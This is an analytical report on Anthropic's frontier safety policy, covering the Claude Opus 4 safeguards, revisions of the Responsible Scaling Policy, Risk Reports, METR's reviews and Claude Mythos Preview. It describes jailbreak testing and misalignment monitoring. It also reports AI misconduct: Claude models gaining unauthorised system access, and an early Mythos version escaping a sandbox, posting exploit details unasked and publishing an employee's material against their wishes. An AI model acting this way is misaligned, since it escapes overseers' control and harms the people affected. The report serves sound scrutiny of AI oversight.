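The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that the model was below the threshold for concluding it was dangerous, but the policy required the company to rule danger out. The company also relied on the planning trial, which used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and on Deloitte's view that the model resembled Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It planned more tests but did not expect them to change the outcome.

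Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need protections stronger than ASL-3. An outside expert spent two days on weapon design with versions of the model that lacked safety training, and found them about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 45% and the older model 41%. Anthropic called this result weak evidence because the test had no clear pass mark, and because comparing each model only with the last one can hide a gradual increase in dangerous capabilities. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic surveyed its own researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher.

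### The protections and the evidence for them

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the ASL-3 requirement to withstand persistent misuse as a duty to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. The company acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand protection against every route, or complete protection against the main ones, but rejected those readings as disproportionate. That position is defensible, but Anthropic decided what the standard meant in the same document in which it concluded that it had met the standard.

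Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's protections across many questions. It was less confident about stopping an attacker who needs only a little help, such as a good plan obtained in one short session. Its own trial had just shown that two days with an unprotected Opus 4 could greatly improve a plan.

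The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems checked for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also offered outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It planned to fix most weaknesses within one to ten days. Some vetted customers could use the model without the classifiers' restrictions on its answers.

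The largest body of evidence came from a public contest to get past earlier classifiers. Of 339 people who succeeded on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. The contest shows that the method can work, but Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past.

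Anthropic tested the new classifiers mainly with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks that researchers had found against an early version of the system, compared with 93.1% for the previous classifiers. These results are strong evidence of protection against known techniques, but weaker evidence of protection against new ones. Researchers did find a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had fixes.

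To test how fast it could respond, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks and split them by date. It generated variations on the older half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days. The share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology set also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

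Another trial tested whether a jailbreak that works is also useful. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had internet search, one had an unprotected model, and one had a protected model plus a tool that ran a known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

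Overall, the report forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the most useful number in the report because outsiders could compare it with what happened. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because at the upper end an attacker working for two months would have such a jailbreak on about twelve days. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse.

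Anthropic gave less evidence about security. It said it had added more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. It limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, so that copying such large files would take a long time. An employee who wanted access needed a physical key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. The company reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related roles, just inside the expected range of 5–10%. It listed certifications and said outside auditors had suggested improvements to the design, but it gave no results from its simulated break-ins.

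Anthropic also withheld the details of its threat models, its account of how partners that host Claude would meet the standard, and some test results and pass marks for weapons-related abilities. The argument for the safeguards depends on routes to a weapon being slow and requiring repeated advice. Outsiders could not check this, although secrecy about such routes is easy to justify. The British and American institutes, which tested Opus 4 before release, were to receive a minimally redacted Capability Report.

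### The change to the security standard

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves its security standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and any "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered other employees who had no lasting access and could not request temporary access.

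Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger behind the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For the lower AI research threshold, it argued that the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

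Critics doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees could request access. One critic noted that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to protect well against organised crime without also protecting against insiders. A stolen model could also spread widely even if the thief had no interest in weapons. A rival developer would have a reason to steal a model that automates an entry-level AI researcher's work.

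The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard, since otherwise the company had little reason to relax the standard just before using it. The critic accepted that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. The rule requiring a second person's approval also gave some protection against the insiders whom the standard now left out. But no outsider could establish whether Anthropic had met the old standard, and a Safeguards Report written after 14 May had to show only that the company met the new one.

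In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in Obsolete on release day, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted another weakened promise. The 2023 policy had promised that Anthropic would define the fourth safety level, including tests that would give early warning of it, before the company reached the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the current policy did define thresholds for the next level. It also pointed to its formal process for changing the policy. Anthropic was right about the thresholds, but the promised warning tests were missing.

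### Whether the published results support the conclusions

Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, mainly for publishing test scores, many of them high, without explaining why the scores indicate safety or what result would change their minds. OpenAI's model o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI judged it just short of its threshold. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison.

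AI Lab Watch called Anthropic's thresholds for the planning trial and the weapons questions "absurd". No group could have reached the upper threshold in the planning trial, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic gave an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it would have required a score of 105%. To reach the threshold on the weapons questions, the model had to match experts on more than 80% of them, although a model could know much less than that and still help a beginner.

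Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks was even vaguer. It named performance on a set of simulated computer networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 generally did better on them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three. Anthropic had also said that a laboratory biology test was too easy to rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it used the test again for the Claude 4 models without repeating the warning.

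Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. Anthropic and OpenAI gave models one attempt at AI research tasks, though a real user can try several times and keep the best answer. When Google DeepMind allowed for repeated attempts, its model's score on one such test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Other researchers improved Meta's methods on a set of cyberattack tests and raised the success rate from 5% to 100%.

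A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post argued that a high pass mark is reasonable because tests of this kind don't require a model to remember and learn over a long project, so a high score may mean little in practice. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe, and agreed that the company should explain its reasoning. Anthropic had acknowledged in the system card that it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world.

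The criticism is strongest where a company declares a model safe. It is weaker against the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic treated unclear evidence as a reason to add protections. Anthropic had also published enough for critics to find the faults in its thresholds. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

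Two proposals for better reporting would address part of the problem. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model, and proposed a standard format for including them. The format would have been useful for Opus 4, because Deloitte advised on the threat models, wrote the weapons questions, questioned the model and marked the planning trial. The other proposal, STREAM, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with this standard and urged developers to be more open where their reporting was still limited. Neither proposal can determine what score is too high, but fuller reports would make it easier to dispute a company's answer.

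### What the report changed

Anthropic decided to use the new protections after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it had any finding that Opus 4 needed them, so the Opus 4 report did not cause the company to build them. That model's predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had produced test results that were part of the reason, so testing influenced the design one model in advance. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before they became compulsory.

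The Opus 4 results mattered more for whether Anthropic could later remove the protections. Anthropic kept open the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Until then, it had to keep the protections because it had not ruled out the danger. The assessments also led Anthropic to treat the two models differently, and it released Sonnet 4 without the new classifiers.

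The safeguards had little effect on access. Opus 4 went on general sale, and the classifiers blocked a narrow range of biological material for most users. In the discussion of the June post, Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much. Opus 4 is a partial exception, because the results determined which of two models got the safeguards.

No source shows that the report changed the release date, and Anthropic's account of the release process mentions no delay. The company could launch Opus 4 while still investigating whether the model had crossed the threshold because the ASL-3 protections were ready.

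## Anthropic's 2026 policy: Risk Reports replace the two reports

In May 2025 Anthropic readily concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the AI research threshold. By February 2026 it was less certain that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below it. On 24 February it rewrote its policy and replaced the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report with a Risk Report, a single assessment of all its released models that it publishes every three to six months.

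### From sabotage reports to Risk Reports

The old policy's threshold for automating entry-level research called for a written case about the risks of a model pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic practised writing one before it had found any model over that threshold. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic was using and selling in summer 2025 would cause serious harm on their own initiative. A model that does much of an AI company's work could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with an internal review and with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts.

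At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because it did not want to rely only on its increasingly subjective finding that the model was below the threshold. In effect, Anthropic did the main work required at the threshold without finding that the model had crossed it. This was good for safety, since a model with bad goals can do damage whether or not it could replace a junior researcher, but it also made the finding about the threshold less important.

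Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold for automating entry-level research. The new policy has a category for AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. This category is easier to apply because a company knows how it uses its own models, but Anthropic removed the threshold just when it was struggling to show that its models were below it. The policy keeps the duty attached to the threshold in a different form. It requires every Risk Report to assess the danger of a model pursuing unintended goals, which it calls misalignment.

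### Why Anthropic stopped promising to hold back

The 2024 policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that this promise could backfire. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

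Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those under ASL-3. It recommends that every developer also make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it. The new list of thresholds drops radiological and nuclear weapons and still has no entry for cyberattacks.

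Anthropic now commits to delaying development or release in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. It has no duty to wait in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case the rewritten policy was designed for. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

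The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, serves part of the old policy's purpose of forcing the company to prepare. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments. It does promise to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it. By April it had met two of the goals by launching a set of unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards.

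### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It is the fourth set of amendments and, as far as the public record shows, was still current in early December. It requires staff to describe each way a catastrophe could happen, the evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, and the protections in place. Staff must then estimate the remaining risk, state whether they believe a model has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

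The two old reports covered dangerous capabilities and safeguards separately. A Risk Report combines them into one estimate of the remaining risk, which is closer to what most readers want to know. But a strong argument about one can then make up for a weak argument about the other. A company can correctly conclude that overall risk is low because its model is not very capable, even if its safeguards would fail for a more capable one.

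Staff must also report where the company's protections differed from those described in the previous report, how the company decided to start using powerful new models internally, and which goals it missed. If Anthropic believes the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must add a comparison with those companies and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

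The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Internal experts write the draft and colleagues comment on it. Version 3.0 required the comments to come from "separate internal reviewers". Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 3.1, although it described that version's amendments as mostly clarifications. Since then it has only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

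Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each Risk Report. It may remove material for reasons such as obeying the law, protecting trade secrets and privacy, or keeping dangerous information from the public. Since version 3.4 of the policy, it has had to disclose each redaction and try to justify it briefly. Anthropic had already done this in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, which ran to more than 100 pages and withheld one appendix. Version 3.4 also allows a report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so that staff do not have to add last-minute changes.

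### When a stronger model arrives between reports

A report every three to six months could easily miss an important release, so Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Models without such an analysis do not raise the baseline, so a series of small improvements should eventually trigger one. The old rule worked in a similar way but set a numerical threshold, a fourfold increase in effective compute, whereas Anthropic now decides what counts as "significantly" more capable.

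The policy also covers some models that Anthropic does not release. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days run from the determination, so Anthropic could use a model internally for longer than that before the public learns of it. This is still an improvement on the 2024 policy, which promised no public summary for unreleased models.

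The first important case was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited group of customers in April 2026. In its risk update on the model, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its work that it did not consider dangerous at that level of capability. It warned that the same rigour would not be enough for stronger models, and that it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low.

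### Outside review and the Trust's new powers

Anthropic intends to have outside experts routinely and publicly review its Risk Reports, but it calls this an experiment. It must arrange a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is that heavily redacted.

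A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways for this to happen:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial part of the reason.

As under the old policy, doubling means making two years' progress in one. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to compare progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

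Under that amendment, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only kept progress steady. Suppose human researchers are running out of ideas, and progress would have halved without AI. Tools that prevent the slowdown have doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would have been, but they don't meet the definition. Anthropic reasons that the trend might simply continue, and the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but the definition also determines when outside review is compulsory. The amendment therefore makes that requirement harder to trigger, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has been triggered.

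Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, lets the Trust get around this problem by seeking a second opinion before it relies on management's account. The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, whatever the models' capabilities. It must approve the reviewers, whereas previously Anthropic only had to consult it. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, test results, protections and risk analyses. The policy does not give the Trust a general veto over releases, and the reviews it requests may be private.

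For a full review, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend on AI companies for their survival. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and may remove only what it has to for legal reasons. It asks them for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge the reasoning, the conclusions and the redactions, and they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each section.

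### Which of the old duties survived

| Duty | October 2024 policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Every three to six months, and for a significantly stronger model | Numerical trigger dropped |
| Burden of proof | Show that the model is below each threshold, or treat it as having crossed | State whether the company believes it has crossed | Dropped |
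| How to test | Use versions without safety training and allow for what attackers could add | Put "significant effort" into investigating the risk | Loosened |
| Safeguards | Show that they meet set criteria | Describe them and discuss how well they work | Loosened |
| Protections not ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Dropped as a general rule |
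| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same, but board and Trust must also approve if competitors' risks play a major role | Kept, with an addition |
| Telling the board and Trust | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval | Loosened |
| Copies for staff | Minimally redacted for some, a summary for others | Unredacted for at least 200, minimally redacted for others with regular clearance | Strengthened |
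| Public version | Summary when the model is deployed | Redacted report on all released models | Fuller, but less often |
| Telling the US government | Notice that a model needs more than ASL-2 | None | Dropped |
| Outside check on procedure | About once a year | About once a year | Kept |

The change in the burden of proof matters most. Doubt about Opus 4 was enough to require stronger protections under the old policy, but under the new one the same doubt would go into the Risk Report, and the two executives would decide what to do about it. Little may change for biological weapons, since Anthropic has promised to keep the ASL-3 protections. The loss is greater for dangers that still lack adequate protections, because doubt about a model's abilities no longer obliges the company to build those protections first.

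In version 3.3, Anthropic also redefined its threshold for new kinds of weapon. In February, a model met the threshold if it gave significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, a model has met it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit, and the resulting weapon could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19. The new wording gives testers a clearer idea of the ability they are looking for.

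### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the 186-page report's four risk ratings had risen, though neither was above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons rose retroactively because Anthropic had discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. Those classifiers were the main new protection in the Safeguards Report for Opus 4. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the gap shows how long an internal assessment can be wrong about a safeguard.

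The report covered Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model, and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic was less confident than before about its rating for automated research because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements, as a model that already passes every task cannot score higher.

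The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how far the company has moved from pass marks to argument. It first claims that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. It then argues that any misalignment staff have already found would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases that last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

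The next part of the argument assumes that some of this is wrong. Anthropic considers its monitoring and other barriers "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a dangerous tendency that staff know about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" if a hidden tendency affects everything the model does. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at covert action than it believes, may recognise when someone is testing them, and may change suddenly as they grow. The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is weak evidence of whether Claude can be trusted.

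### What METR found

Outside review has already changed the text of Anthropic's reports. After METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March 2026, and METR wrote a second review. The same happened in the spring with the first Risk Report's section on automated research. METR published its original and updated reviews together in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The updated review kept METR's main objection, that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

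Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions. The right of veto is still hard to reconcile with the freedom the policy promises reviewers in a full outside review.

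Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's opening claim about covert ability more convincing than its later claims about the models' tendencies and the barriers around them. Reassurance based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, so their agreement about the July models is only weak evidence that the next ones will also be low-risk.

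Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If they are right, a "low" rating is less informative than it appears, because Anthropic might have given a more dangerous model the same rating.

Some examples redacted from the public report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main protections, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The policy defines a heavily redacted report by this kind of omission, but it requires an outside review only if the models are also highly capable.

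Anthropic widened METR's access the same month. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The METR staff would also get company hardware and a workspace, and Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis.

METR published two documents on 5 November after extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The policy defines only one threshold for automated AI research, and a model that crosses it counts as highly capable. If those models had crossed it, Anthropic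 should have been required to get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on them, with no right of veto.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of the wider access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the important redactions in general terms. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. Anthropic had removed nothing from what the October reviewers wrote, though they had seen less.

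### Fuller disclosure and a weaker link to action

There is a good case that the new system is better. The public now gets long reports that cover some unreleased models and admit mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, lists several of the disclosures. In one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had often let grading during training influence the models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but conceals what it is doing. These disclosures would not fit naturally into an argument that a particular model is below a threshold.

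METR also favours regular assessments of a whole company. In a June 2026 progress report, it called them much more promising for assessing misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. An AI company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, so a check at release can come too late to prevent sabotage inside the company. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the danger from ordinary misuse begins when the public gets access.

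In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place promises it will not keep. This defence of the change is strongest if Anthropic would have abandoned the old commitment under pressure anyway. But a company that drops a promise before the pressure arrives avoids the embarrassment of breaking it, which was one of the few things that made a voluntary promise binding. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

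Disclosure is also less useful when nobody can tell whether a claim has proved false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may just teach models to do well on the existing tests. Anthropic's policy does not define "low" or "very low", whereas the Safeguards Report for Opus 4 at least included a forecast of how often a powerful public jailbreak would be available.

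Events in summer 2026 give some idea of how findings lead to action under the new policy. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security testing. A few days later the British AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. Anthropic cited recent security incidents when it raised its misalignment rating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August 2026, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes made over the previous month, and Cotra notes that the company reported slowing some of its training to improve safety.

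The incidents therefore influenced both the rating and the company's practice, but there is no sign that the rating itself required any of the changes. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but that is not evidence that the rating required withholding it, since the company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

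## Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026): what decided who could use it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without a general release. Anthropic restricted access largely because the model could break into computer systems, a danger for which the company's policy had no threshold.

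### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them without help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could do both in every major operating system and web browser.

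Users also needed little expertise to use the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

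| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 67% | 83% |
| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Taking full control of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
| Exploiting a given flaw within two hours (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 |

The two lower rows come from academic tests that did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploit-building was hard enough for the model in April. The model had succeeded in every attempt at an older set of hacking challenges.

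The Firefox result is less alarming than it looks because the test left out some of the browser's defences and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic reported in the system card that outside testers also found limits. The model completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. It failed in a simulation of an industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (a sealed-off test computer). In its own evaluation, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British AI Security Institute described the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast.

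### From internal use to limited release

Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, for some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, the day the rewritten policy took effect.

The review missed a good deal, and Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how much risk early versions of the model posed when it first let staff use them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version published an employee's internal technical material against the employee's wishes. Anthropic counted a few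 dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and changed the model's training in response.

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the limited release, many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. Project Glasswing had eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

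The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of activity: clearly prohibited uses such as building computer worms, risky ones such as writing exploits, and everyday ones such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers did not block any of these, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. Safety in cybersecurity therefore depended mostly on choosing trustworthy customers and noticing any misuse. Anthropic kept its classifiers against biological weapons in place.

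The early access caused a dispute over whether Anthropic had followed its policy. On 7 April, Anthropic published the analysis that the policy requires whenever it "publicly" deploys a significantly stronger model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that this was weeks late, because if giving the model to 40 organisations counted as public deployment, so did giving it earlier to companies whose software runs much of the internet. That is a fair reading, but the policy does not define public deployment, so nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether the analysis was late.

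According to the post, it is less clear that Anthropic broke its separate 30-day rule for internal models, because the policy set no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days. In May Anthropic revised its rules for updates on individual models.

### Why the policy did not require the restriction

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

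The policy's treatment of cyberattacks explains why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed investigation. Its examples included discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, which is very close to what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic had not set a threshold because it did not yet know where to put one. It also thought the benefits to defenders might make stronger protections unnecessary. Meanwhile, it would consider giving users different levels of access to such models, or releasing them in phases.

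In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities too dangerous for general release, but by then it had removed the entry on cyber abilities from its policy. Version 3.0 of the policy set four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Version 3.4, published three months after the decision on Mythos Preview, kept the same four subjects.

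On all four subjects, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Mythos Preview was still low. For new kinds of biological weapon, it said the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The policy's thresholds would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model to the public with its usual biological protections.

Anthropic's supplementary risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), could not have justified the restriction either. It covers possible harm from the model's own misaligned actions and excludes deliberate misuse by people. It also excludes dangers from outside use because the model was not generally available. The restriction was therefore one of the assumptions behind the "very low" rating.

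Anthropic could therefore make a decision of this size outside the formal process. No rule set the standard of evidence or required Anthropic to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the decision. In its account, Anthropic does not say who made it. Anthropic had also not committed to any test that the model or its safeguards must pass before the restriction could end. It could have reversed the decision the following week without breaking a promise or amending the policy.

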